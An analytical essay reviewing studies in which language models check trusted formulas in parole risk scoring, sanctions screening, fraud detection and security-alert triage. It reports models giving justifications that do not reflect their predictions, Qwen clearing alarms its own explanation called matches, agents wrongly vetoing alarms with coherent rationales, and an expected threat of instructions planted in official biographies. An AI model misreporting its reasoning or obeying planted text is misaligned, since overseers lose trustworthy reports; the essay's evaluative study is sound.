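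Studies of offenders' risk scores mostly agree. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, staff in Ontario changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the changes were upward. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals. If staff were mainly correcting for rare facts that the score missed, we would expect more downward changes, because some of those facts, such as illness and frailty, lower the risk. Fear of blame seems a likelier explanation, because a released prisoner who commits a crime may end up in the news, but nobody finds out whether a detained prisoner would have reoffended.

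*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in prediction from overrides by US federal supervision officers. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent et al., 2022) cites earlier studies in which overrides made a score for young offenders less predictive.

A hotline for reports of child maltreatment provides a counterexample. A software fault had caused the hotline's tool to show some wrong risk scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault to study when staff departed from the tool. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was wrong. A miscalculated score may be easier to catch than a missing input, because other information in front of the staff contradicts it. Rudin worries about the same kind of error in COMPAS, where entries can be mistyped, and a monitor might do well to start with such errors.

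### The argument for a language model

A language model might succeed where most judges fail. The argument runs:

1. Formulas miss rare, decisive facts.
2. Those facts often appear in text, such as case notes and transcripts.
3. A language model can process all of the text.
4. So a language model can find the broken-leg cases.

Formulas almost inevitably miss rare facts, because two people with a condition in a sample of 4,000 are too few to estimate a reliable weight for it. But rarity also limits how much a monitor can improve accuracy. If one case in a hundred is a broken-leg case, catching every one would raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. That gain is small on average, but it is not small for the people whose cases are corrected.

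Louisiana law uses a risk score to bar thousands of prisoners from early release and allows no exceptions, as ProPublica reported in *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025). The man in the headline was more than halfway through a 20-year drug sentence and had a clean disciplinary record, but his "moderate" rating made him ineligible for parole.

This may be a broken-leg case, but near-blindness rules out much less than a broken leg does, since a nearly blind man can still sell drugs. His age may be the stronger evidence, and a formula can easily include age. Judging whether the score was wrong would require knowing how often nearly blind 70-year-olds get arrested after release, and there are probably too few of them to tell.

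The premise about text is well supported. Nath, Hong and colleagues (*Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings*, 2025) used a language model to turn at least 80,000 short messages between residents of low-security correctional facilities into lists of numbers. Predictions of reoffending based on these numbers were 30% more accurate than predictions based only on what officials knew before the residents arrived. Parole hearings should be a rich source too. Hong, who analysed 35,105 California hearings in a doctoral thesis, notes that they produce transcripts but almost no structured data.

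Still, a signal spread over thousands of everyday messages is ordinary evidence rather than a broken-leg case, and a formula could use it once someone had turned it into an input. A hearing transcript may also omit the decisive fact, since it covers only what the prisoner and the board chose to talk about.

Until recently, language models could not process all the text at once. When GPT-3 was current, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI pointed out that parole transcripts averaged 10,000 words, while most models had worked on passages of 500 to 1,000. *Judge AI* (2026), which compared GPT-4o with human judges, still used a trial judgment nearly twice as long as the model could accept, so the model had to summarise it in two halves. A summary could easily omit a broken leg, because a detail that appears only once is the easiest to leave out. Current models can take a whole transcript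 at once, so this objection mostly no longer applies.

The conclusion also requires that the model can distinguish a decisive fact from one that is only vivid or plausible. The weaker bail judges had plenty of information and failed to do this. Language models have one advantage over these judges, which is that an institution can run each case separately, so yesterday's violent offence by somebody else cannot affect today's result. But a model may have learned which facts people usually treat as alarming, whether or not those facts predict anything in the cases at hand.

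*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) contains an example in which a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, predicted reoffending from the same table of facts that a statistical model used. Its predictions added nothing to what the table already provided. Its explanations stressed the defendants' prior history, which usually predicts reoffending but did not in this sample. The test was hard, since nothing else in the table predicted much either, and far better models now exist. But this is the kind of mistake to worry about, because almost any reader would find an explanation based on prior history plausible.

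Models may also share the human tendency to overestimate risk. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study, language models consistently gave higher overall risk scores than human experts did. The case descriptions were made up, so there is no way to tell which scores were more accurate.

None of this tests the missing premise directly, but a researcher could do so by editing transcripts. One version would mention, in a single dull sentence, a stroke that left the prisoner unable to walk. Another would add a lurid account of the original crime that had no bearing on the prisoner's prospects. A good monitor would react strongly to the stroke and hardly at all to the lurid account.

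### GPT-5 and 113 parole hearings

The closest existing test is *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026), in which seven language models assessed the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. The baseline was a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases, each described by 91 variables from administrative records. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than this baseline, although it had not been trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

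That result is striking because, for seventy years, flexible judgement had mostly matched formulas or done worse. It also conflicts with *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, by Brown, Yan and colleagues, which found that models trained on local data did better than large language models on hospital records. The inputs may explain the difference. GPT-5 had a transcript that the parole baseline never used, so its success could come from better information, better judgement or both. A fitted model that also used the transcripts would help to separate these explanations.

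The baseline is probably the model from an earlier study, in which Laqueur and Copus estimated that a parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests. The model was validated, but it combined several machine-learning algorithms, so it was not as transparent as a scorecard. It is probably also harder to beat than a simple scorecard.

The 2026 paper is still forthcoming, and its abstract gives neither accuracy figures nor margins of error, but the sample size gives some idea of the uncertainty. Suppose 34 of the 113 people had a new arrest, and a model scores a person with a new arrest above a person without one 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around that 70% would run from about 59% to 81%. Comparing two models on the same people narrows the uncertainty about the gap between them, but a small gap could easily be luck. Testing seven language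 models also makes it more likely that at least one beats the baseline by luck. If all eight predictors were equally good and their errors unrelated, the baseline would come first only one time in eight.

Broken legs probably don't explain GPT-5's lead, whatever its size. If one case in a hundred involved a broken leg, the whole sample would contain about one. If the lead is real, it most likely comes from weighing ordinary evidence better across many cases, which is useful but is a different skill from spotting broken legs.

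Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. (Language models that review fraud cases have a similar problem.) This matters more when a model is used to override a formula than when it is used only to predict. People can trust a predictor on its record alone, but the case for overriding a formula in a broken-leg case rests on a particular fact. If GPT-5 cites a prisoner's stroke, staff can confirm the stroke in the medical file, but they cannot assume that it influenced the prediction. It is safer for the board to override the formula only if the confirmed fact would justify doing so regardless of the model's rating.

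### What a test of overriding would measure

The parole study had GPT-5 assess every case, so it shows whether the model or the baseline predicts better overall. But a board that wants to keep its formula and let the model correct it needs to know how accurate the model is on the cases where the two disagree.

Suppose GPT-5 and the baseline each give a yes-or-no prediction for all 113 people and disagree about 30. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If GPT-5 is right in 17 and the baseline in 13, GPT-5 gets four more predictions right overall. Letting GPT-5 override the baseline at every disagreement gives the same gain, because it amounts to replacing the baseline with GPT-5.

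An overrider does better only by choosing which disagreements to override. If GPT-5 overrode just the 10 in which it could point to a decisive fact, and was right in 8 of them, the combination would get six more cases right than the baseline alone and two more than GPT-5 alone. A model that was less accurate than the baseline overall could still be a good overrider if it chose its cases well.

Such a test needs far more than 113 transcripts. Flipping a fair coin would give the right answer in at least 17 of 30 disagreements about 29% of the time. Researchers would need about 200 disagreements, or roughly 750 transcripts at the same rate of disagreement, to have a good chance of distinguishing a model that is right in 60% of disagreements from chance.

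They would also need to score both predictors against what happened after release. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares three language models with human decisions in 150 cases. But agreement with a human decision is weak evidence of accuracy when most people making those decisions do worse than an algorithm, as most of the bail judges did.

Disagreements are easier to check when the formula rates a prisoner as low risk and the model rates the same prisoner as high risk. The board can record the model's rating without acting on it (*shadow running*), release the prisoner as it otherwise would, and see what happens. When the formula rates a prisoner as high risk and the model disagrees, the prisoner usually stays in prison, so nobody learns which rating was right. To find out, a board could release some of these prisoners as a trial, or use differences in leniency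 between its members, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges.

That is awkward, because a case like the Louisiana one calls for a veto. A mistaken added alarm also does more harm here than in a bank, because it can keep someone in prison for years.

A cautious board might let the model only mark a passage and refer the case to a person. But that person then has to decide whether the passage matters, and nine in ten of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they made that kind of decision. The board would therefore have to track how accurate its members' overrides are, as well as the model's.

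## Language models checking name matches in sanctions screening

Sanctions screening checks whether a customer is a person or company on a government list. A passport or company register can usually settle this, whereas a parole board may never learn whether an override was right. Banks must not serve anyone on these lists, so they compare the names of customers and payees with every entry. Their software uses *fuzzy matching*, a family of fixed formulas that score how alike two pieces of text are. The fuzzy matcher is the trusted model here, and a language model can check the pairs of names that it scores as similar.

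### How a formula compares two names

The best-known formula, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) needed to turn one string into another. Dividing that number by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, which software usually shows on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) uses "NPC International" as an example. "N.P.C. Int'l" is another way to write that name, while "NVC International" is a different company. Turning "NPC International" into "N.P.C. Int'l" takes 12 edits: three added full stops, an apostrophe in place of the first "e", and eight deleted letters. On a 17-character string, that gives a similarity score of 29. "NVC International" needs one edit and scores 94.

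The same calculation on more of the study's examples gives these scores:

| Listed string | Candidate | Same party or address? | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPC International | N.P.C. Int'l | Yes | 12 | 29 |
| NPC International | NVC International | No | 1 | 94 |
| Via Lorenzo Rocci 14 | Via L. Rocci, No. 14 | Yes | 11 | 45 |
| Via Lorenzo Rocci 14 | Via Lorenzo Ricci 12 | No | 2 | 90 |
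| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd | Yes | 4 | 78 |
| Havin Bank Limited | Haven Banking Co. | No | 9 | 50 |

The formula gives every character the same weight, although nearly all the information that identifies the company is in the three letters before "International". In the Havin Bank example, the formula ranks the true variant higher, but a bank that flags only scores of 80 or more would still miss it.

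Banks have to choose that threshold themselves. OFAC (2014), the US Treasury office that publishes the main American lists, declines to recommend one for its search tool. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but produces more false alarms.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. If the software removes punctuation and expands "intl" to "international", "N.P.C. Int'l" becomes an exact match. But "NVC International" still scores 94, and no list of abbreviations can recover "Lorenzo" from "L."

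Other formulas make different mistakes. According to *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), OFAC's tool combines Soundex, which matches names that sound alike, with Jaro-Winkler, which gives extra weight to the start of a name, and a third algorithm. RapidFuzz, a widely used software library, offers a "token set" score, which is 100 whenever one string contains all the words of the other. This score finds people who leave out a middle name, but it also matches a short, common name to every longer name that contains it.

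### The Federal Reserve Board study

Allen and Hatfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They compared each of these 689 strings with an identical copy, a different way of writing it, a similar string for a different party or place, and an unrelated string, for a total of 2,756 comparisons. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the close matches and reviewed its suggestions in small batches.

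They then had a large and a small model from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova) score every pair from 0 to 100. The strongest fuzzy method cleaned up punctuation and abbreviations, then applied a "weighted ratio", which chooses among several formulas based on the lengths of the strings. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the large models raised 92% fewer false positives than this method and found 11% more true matches. The small models raised 80% fewer false positives and also found 11% more true matches.

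The language models' lead in true matches was 40% over the ordinary formulas on raw text. Cleaning up the text cut that lead to about 17%, and the weighted ratio cut it to 11%. So most of the apparent improvement in detection came from patterns that a short list of abbreviations could handle. The models' advantage in false positives hardly changed, because cleaning up the text doesn't help with names like "NVC International".

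The difference is also larger than 11% on hard cases. Of the 2,756 pairs, 1,378 were true matches, and 689 of those were identical strings, which every method gets right. Even if the large models found all 1,378 matches, an 11% lead means the weighted ratio found only about 1,240, so it would have missed roughly 140 of the 689 rewritten strings, or one in five.

The language models mostly gave scores near 0 or 100, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 barely affected their results. This is convenient for a bank that doesn't know where to set the threshold. But the scores may not help much in picking out doubtful cases for human review, since a wrong answer can also have a score of 2 or 98. The instructions asked for a single number with no explanation, so a reviewer would have only the score to judge by.

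In this part of the study, the language models scored every pair, so the results show how well they would do as replacements for the fuzzy matcher. That would be impractical for payments. The large models took 0.45 seconds per pair on average, more than 10,000 times as long as the fuzzy formulas. Checking one customer against a list of 7,000 entries, one pair at a time, would take nearly an hour, while a fuzzy formula would need about an eighth of a second. (These models are now more than a year old, but a gap of four orders of magnitude will not close soon.)

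### How the cascade works

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade with four steps:

1. If the two strings are identical, the pair scores 100.
2. Otherwise, the software calculates the weighted ratio. If it is below 45, the pair scores 0.
3. If the ratio is above 98, the pair scores 100.
4. If the ratio is between 45 and 98, the language model scores the pair, and its score stands.

"NVC International" also scores about 94 on the weighted ratio, so the language model would decide that case. At a bank that normally flags scores of 85 or more, the model would be vetoing an alert if it cleared the name. It could also add an alert for a pair that scored 60. The uncertain band is so wide that the fuzzy matcher decides only the easiest cases.

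On 400 comparisons, the cascade cut the large models' average running time from 180 seconds to 99, a reduction of 45%. Using only the fastest large model cut it to 49 seconds. Accuracy was almost the same as when the language models scored everything. (The measure was the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of true matches found, and it was about 99% for every version.)

The saving depends heavily on the mix of cases. Half the pairs in the main test were identical or unrelated by design, whereas in live screening nearly every comparison is between a customer and an unrelated entry. The fuzzy matcher should therefore be able to settle a much larger share of live comparisons. But each customer is compared with thousands of entries, and many unrelated names score above 45. A made-up firm called "Apex International" scores above 80 against "NPC International", and it would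 score about as high against any other listed company with a short name followed by "International". A bank might need to call the language model many times for one customer, or use a narrower band.

Allen and Hatfield chose the limits from how the weighted ratio related to the right answers in their data. An upper limit below 98 let in more false positives, and a lower limit above 45 would start to lose true matches. This is a sensible method, but the finding of no lost accuracy comes from the same data used to set the limits, so a bank would have to check the limits on new names.

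### How far the results carry over

The test's largest gap is that it contains no names of individuals. Allen and Hatfield left them out because the lists include many phonetic spellings of such names, which the study did not set out to assess. They also used only ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States), chosen because they could check the results. Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common origin languages on OFAC's lists, so the test leaves out much of what makes screening difficult.

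Language models may well be worse at matching names in non-Latin scripts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 601 pairs of names and asked in Marathi whether they belonged to the same person. The model recognised 35.1% of the true pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi. It still rejected nearly all the false pairs. Current large models are much better, and the test included pairs of pseudonyms and birth names, which are harder to match than spelling variants. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a monitor that tends to answer "different person" will appear very good at clearing false alarms while also dismissing true matches.

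Having GPT-4o write the close matches may also have made the test easier for other language models, which learned from similar text and may handle its abbreviations more easily than the typing errors and odd spellings in real payment records. "Haven Banking Co." counts as harmless only because the researchers asked for a name that should not match, but a sanctioned bank might choose such a name to avoid detection.

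A larger dataset avoids some of these problems. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public registers, with labels based on professional analysts' decisions. The records include dates and identity numbers, and are written in several scripts. The existing matcher, a simple statistical model with 18 inputs, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 91.3%, while GPT-4o reached 99.0%. The gap is bigger than it looks, because answering "same" for every pair would score 87.0%.

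A combined score does not show whether a method's errors are false matches or missed ones. The simple matcher missed only 0.6% of the true matches, but about 16% of the pairs it called matches were wrong. Under 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's matches were wrong, but it missed 8% of the true ones. GPT-4o missed 0.9%. The language models' errors mostly involved names in different scripts and small discrepancies, such as a date that was off by one day. For a bank that uses the simple matcher to raise alarms and a language model to veto them, GPT-4o would have been a much safer choice than the newer Claude model, at least with these instructions.

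### What the language model never gets to check

In Allen and Hatfield's cascade, if a sanctioned company's new name scores 40 against its entry on the sanctions list, the software drops the pair and nobody reviews it. A more accurate language model would not help, because the pair never reaches it.

The same problem arises at the top of the scale. Smith and colleagues describe two people called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, with different fathers and different identity numbers. The simple matcher gave the pair 0.98 out of 1. Allen and Hatfield's cascade would have scored the identical names 100 at its first step, and the language model would not have compared the identity numbers. When an innocent customer shares a listed person's name, this kind of error is less serious because it just takes up some of a reviewer's time. It would still make sense to let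 the model check exact matches too, provided it received the full records.

*Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (OFSI, 2026) describes a £160,000 fine that OFSI, the UK office that enforces financial sanctions, imposed on Bank of Scotland. A sanctioned person had opened an account there in February 2023 with a British passport. The name on the passport differed from the sanctions list entry by two changed letters, one extra letter and a missing middle name. The bank's sanctions screening raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.

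A language model that reviewed only alarms could not have caught this. A cascade with a lower limit of 45 probably would have sent the pair to the model, since the spellings were so similar. But a better list would have been enough without a model. The bank's separate screening for politicians and other prominent people, which used a commercial list containing the passport spelling, raised an alarm the next day. Two weeks later, a reviewer found that the customer had been on the sanctions lists but concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed the name, when only the EU had. Another £75,000 arrived before the bank restricted the account.

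Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, measured how often the first stage misses listed people whose names have Turkish spellings. The test used 7,103 entries from the UK and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of them listed people under various spellings. With a threshold of 85, fuzzy matching found all the listed people whose names matched exactly but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding a second search, which used a language model to turn names into lists of numbers and then compared those lists, raised the 69% to 74% but also raised the total number of alarms from 5,823 to 7,383.

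### Letting a model clear alarms

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, then had three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, decide which alarms to dismiss. The written policy allowed them to dismiss an alarm only if the birth dates clearly conflicted or the names were clearly different. Spelling variants and small date errors did not count as differences.

For comparison, a simple rule cleared customers only when their birth date conflicted with the listed person's. Of the 1,653 innocent customers whom fuzzy matching had flagged, the rule left 298 for human investigators. DeepSeek's model left 206, Alibaba's Qwen left 86 and Google's Gemma left 7. Most of the models' further reduction came from customers who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname, whom a date rule cannot clear.

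The models also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had reached them. Huyut had preregistered a safety test that a model would pass if its miss rate was at most two percentage points worse than the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed, but the rule had missed 1.8% of the listed people when it should have missed none. Huyut traced these misses to a bug that had given 21 listed customers birth dates that conflicted with the list. The models had often failed to apply the policy to those dates, which made them look safer by comparison. Without the 21 customers, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. Designers who test a monitor can likewise use a simple system whose correct results are known in advance to expose mistakes in the test itself.

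The models missed matches for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly treated small date errors as conflicts, against the policy, and Gemma mostly mistook spelling variants for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen described the name and date as compatible and then cleared the alarm anyway, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary code could catch that contradiction. Huyut suggests leaving dates to code and using the model only for names, but did not test this combination. Larger models, or the same ones with reasoning switched on, might also make fewer mistakes.

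Suppose a review costs £20 and each missed person costs £160,000, as at Bank of Scotland. The break-even rule for vetoes then allows at most one wrong veto in 8,000. A model that wrongly clears 1.6% of listed people would meet that standard if fewer than about one alarm in 130 were a true match, which is plausible for many banks. But the law forbids payments involving listed people no matter how much a bank saves on reviews, and a regulator might be much harsher on a bank that had knowingly accepted such a miss rate.

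### Two models with opposed roles

OpenSanctions, which maintains the database behind the study by Smith and colleagues, uses a second language model as a safeguard when finding records in different lists that describe the same person. As OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* explains, a conventional name matcher first proposes pairs of records. One language model, acting as an analyst, decides whether they match. Another, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons not to trust that decision. If the models disagree, the pair goes to a person.

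The instructions differ by type of list. For terrorist groups, they warn against merging the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA. For senior politicians, they point out that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date.

In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two Chinese politician records that matched on name, birth month and ethnicity. The reviewer model flagged that one record listed a delegate for Ningxia and the other a delegate for Gansu. Delegates represent a specific province, so the pair went to a person for review. In another case, the name matcher gave a score of 0.97 to two Austrian records with the same job title, "substitute member of the municipal council", one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. The language model identified these as different villages and kept the records separate.

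Both corrections relied on text that a name matcher does not use, but that text can also mislead a model. OpenSanctions reports that models have had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister, and it expects that somebody will eventually plant instructions to language models in an official biography. OpenSanctions prefers official sources and links each claim to its source so that people can check the claim later.

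These are examples rather than error rates, and merging records in a database carries different risks from clearing a bank customer. The reviewer model helps only when it disagrees with the first model. Two models that learned from similar text may both mistake an unfamiliar transliteration for a different name, so the case never reaches a person. Huyut recommends that staff check a sample of the alarms that a model has cleared, since any sanctioned people it missed would be among them. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) advises banks to research a possible match themselves and to talk to OFAC before blocking a payment, unless the match is exact or they have other evidence. A bank that follows this advice already has people investigating alarms who could also check the sample.

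## An investigating agent placed after a fraud classifier

The language models that cleared Huyut's sanctions alarms had only the names and dates that came with each alarm. An *agent* can look further, as a human investigator would. It is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search, and choose what to look up before it answers. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) placed an agent after a fraud classifier and compared the two on the same payments.

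### The classifier and the agent

The payments come from PaySim, a simulated mobile-money service with 6.4 million transactions, of which 8,213 (0.13%) are fraudulent. The trusted model is a set of 300 boosted trees. It is only partly transparent, but software can split any score into contributions from each input.

An early version had an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks frauds above other payments) of 0.998 out of 1, but Sharma found a serious flaw in testing. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment to within one currency unit in 99.45% of the simulated frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments, which is almost certainly a quirk of the simulator. Without the sender's balances, average precision fell to 0.77.

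The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024 that is far behind the best models of 2026. It used four tools to investigate payments that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. The tools returned the transaction details; the classifier's score and the five inputs that had affected it most; the accounts' links to other accounts; and the payment's distances to the two nearest past frauds and the two nearest past legitimate payments. The agent had to consult at least two of these sources, then answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and explain its answer in writing.

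### Eight vetoes

A random sample would have contained almost no frauds, so Sharma picked 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate payments. Counting scores of 0.5 or more as fraud, the classifier was right about 43 of the 60, and the agent was right about 39. They disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was right about two of them. In all eight, the classifier had raised an alarm and the agent vetoed it because a legitimate reference case was closer to the payment than a fraudulent one. The agent added no alarms and never escalated, so it left 15 of the classifier's 17 errors in place.

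One of the wrong vetoes concerned a fraudulent cash-out of 411,566.70, larger than about 94% of cash-outs. The money went to an account with an opening balance of zero that had received transfers from nine different senders. The classifier scored the payment 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that nine senders could be suspicious, but it answered "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate case was 0.014 away and the nearest fraud was 0.072 away.

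The number of senders was the one important fact that the classifier lacked, because this version of it had no inputs about links between accounts. It pointed towards fraud, and the agent set it aside. Such links can matter a great deal. When Sharma planted rings of five colluding accounts in the data, a classifier without link data caught 30 of 39 test payments from the rings, while one with link data caught all 39. (Other payments from the same rings were in the training data, which made this easier.)

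The distances were poor grounds for overruling a trained classifier. They give every input the same weight, whereas the classifier has learned which inputs matter. The tool also returned two fraudulent and two legitimate cases every time, so only their distances could favor one label over the other. If the tool had more legitimate cases than frauds to search, the nearest legitimate case would tend to be closer than the nearest fraud for almost any payment.

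Similar cases are more useful when their labels can vary. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, gave open-weight models the 20 most similar past payments with their labels. On PaySim, this raised the F1 score of one model, Gemma 3-12B, from 0.00 to 0.71. (Some of the gain may come from the simulator's quirk, if the inputs included the sender's balances.)

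But a simple vote among the same cases can often work just as well. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) gave four small and medium-sized language models the eight nearest cases for each prediction, across 19 datasets, and compared the models with a vote that gave nearer cases more weight. The vote was right 85.5% of the time and the best language model 85.3%, while the other three were significantly worse. When five to seven of the eight cases had the same label, the models added more errors than they fixed by departing from the vote. When the labels were evenly split, three of the four models beat the vote, so a bank might get more from a language model by using it only for those predictions.

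### The same vetoes at a realistic base rate

The agent made two correct vetoes and six wrong ones, which is weak evidence that it makes things worse. If each veto were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the agent chose its vetoes better than chance, because Sharma gives only a total for the classifier's 43 correct decisions. Suppose the classifier flagged 20 of the 30 frauds. It would then have raised 7 false alarms, and the agent would have vetoed 6 of the 20 correct alarms (30%) and 2 of the 7 false ones (29%). Vetoing alarms at random would have done about as well. The agent did better than random if the classifier flagged fewer than 20 frauds, and worse if it flagged more.

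The balanced sample also obscures the trade-off between missed frauds and false alarms. The agent vetoed 6 of 30 frauds and 2 of 30 legitimate payments, but in Sharma's test data, only 184 of the 103,165 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 were frauds. At the same rates, the agent would dismiss about 37 frauds and cancel about 6,900 false alarms. Its accuracy would then be 6.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's, although it was lower on the balanced sample.

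Whether that is a good trade depends on what reviews and missed frauds cost. If a review costs $20, the vetoes save about $138,000 and, by the break-even rule, are worthwhile if each missed fraud costs less than about $3,750. If the simulator's currency were dollars, the missed cash-out alone would cost about three times what all the vetoes saved.

These estimates rest on a few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the veto rate is 8% to 39% for frauds and 1% to 22% for legitimate payments, so the agent might lose 14 to 71 frauds and cancel about 800 to 23,000 false alarms. The 103,165 payments also come from a different version of the classifier. The version that selected the agent's cases had an additional input that measured how unusual each payment was.

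Fraud is so rare in this uncertain band because Sharma's training method inflated the classifier's scores. To make the trees respond to rare frauds, Sharma counted each one as heavily as about 774 legitimate payments, which is a common technique. If the classifier is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.5 means a true fraud probability of about 1 in 775, and the cash-out's score of 0.677 means about 0.3%.

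A monitor that treats such a score as a probability will badly overestimate the risk. The designer can make a similar mistake by assuming that scores between 0.2 and 0.8 mark the doubtful cases. Here, that band covered 8% of all payments, and fraud was hardly more common in it (0.18%) than among payments overall (0.13%). Published studies offer little help with this. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none that reported calibration or gave clean figures for the delay or dollar cost of each decision.

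### An escalation rule written afterwards

The agent never escalated a case, so Sharma wrote a rule to do it. A case goes to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Otherwise the agent's verdict stands. The rule escalated two of the 60 cases, including the cash-out, and the agent had been wrong about both.

Sharma calls the rule exploratory because it came from inspecting the same 60 cases. Its apparent success could easily be luck, because six of the eight disagreements were the agent's errors, and two disagreements picked at random would both be errors 54% of the time. No case tested the lower limit of 0.35, because the agent disagreed only with scores above 0.5.

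Even if reviewers decided both escalated cases correctly, the combined system would get 41 cases right, fewer than the classifier's 43. Escalating all eight disagreements could raise the total to 45. But every disagreement was a veto, so this would send all eight alarms back to the reviewers, and the agent would save them no work.

### Coherent reasons for wrong vetoes

The study's firmest lesson is that a bank cannot take a coherent rationale as a sign that a veto is correct, because the agent gave one for each of its six wrong vetoes. The two correct vetoes also cited a nearer legitimate case, so a reviewer could not have used that argument to tell correct vetoes from wrong ones.

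The explanation for the cash-out followed logically from the evidence it cited, whereas Qwen's explanations in Huyut's test often contradicted its verdicts. The transcript included the distances, but a reviewer would have needed to know that they were weak evidence. Sharma did not test whether fraud analysts would notice this.

Other research suggests that many readers would not. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to maths problems were correct. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's justification. In larger tests with language models as judges, more accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because these models' errors were harder to spot. Rewording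 the justifications did not help, but adding outside information, such as a fact check, did. The study used maths and general-knowledge questions rather than fraud cases, but a bank should allow for the possibility that a stronger monitor will make fewer wrong vetoes and justify them more convincingly.

That is a reason to be cautious about results based on experts' approval. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system that investigates suspicious cases at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. Experts accepted 82% of its analyses, and investigations per day rose by 387%. This is good evidence that the system saves time but, like agreement with human parole decisions, weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

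### Larger tests and real payments

Agents also wrongly veto real alarms in computer security. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alarms that software had raised on recorded network activity, 225 of them from attacks. All the designs used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and could search the surrounding logs. Every design dismissed at least 40% of the alarms from attacks.

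Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own verdict corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent can dismiss an alarm only if there is positive evidence that the alarm is harmless or if the search has been thorough enough. The system cut the share of missed attack alarms to 3.1%. However, they based the design on errors they had found in these same alarms.

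A much simpler method, keeping every alarm from two detection rules for web-server errors and dismissing the rest, would have worked even better on this sample. Those two rules had raised 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no harmless ones, so the method would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alarms, with no false alarms. An operator would not have known in advance which rules to keep, but the comparison shows that the agents' scores on this sample are weak evidence of their skill as investigators.

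The best evidence on real payments comes from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on 16,140 past payments that Coinbase's existing system had allowed, 813 of them fraudulent. The models could only add alarms, so the study doesn't test vetoes. For comparison, the researchers trained boosted trees on more than 100 inputs, including summaries of each customer's history.

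When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the current payment, its sensitivity to fraud was 21.6 percentage points lower than the trees'. When it also saw up to 15 of the customer's recent payments, its sensitivity was 5 points higher than the trees' and its precision was about the same, though it blocked slightly more payments. The improvement came from the history itself. Among customers with at least three earlier payments, the model blocked 4.5% of payments when it had the right history and 60.6% when the researchers substituted another customer's.

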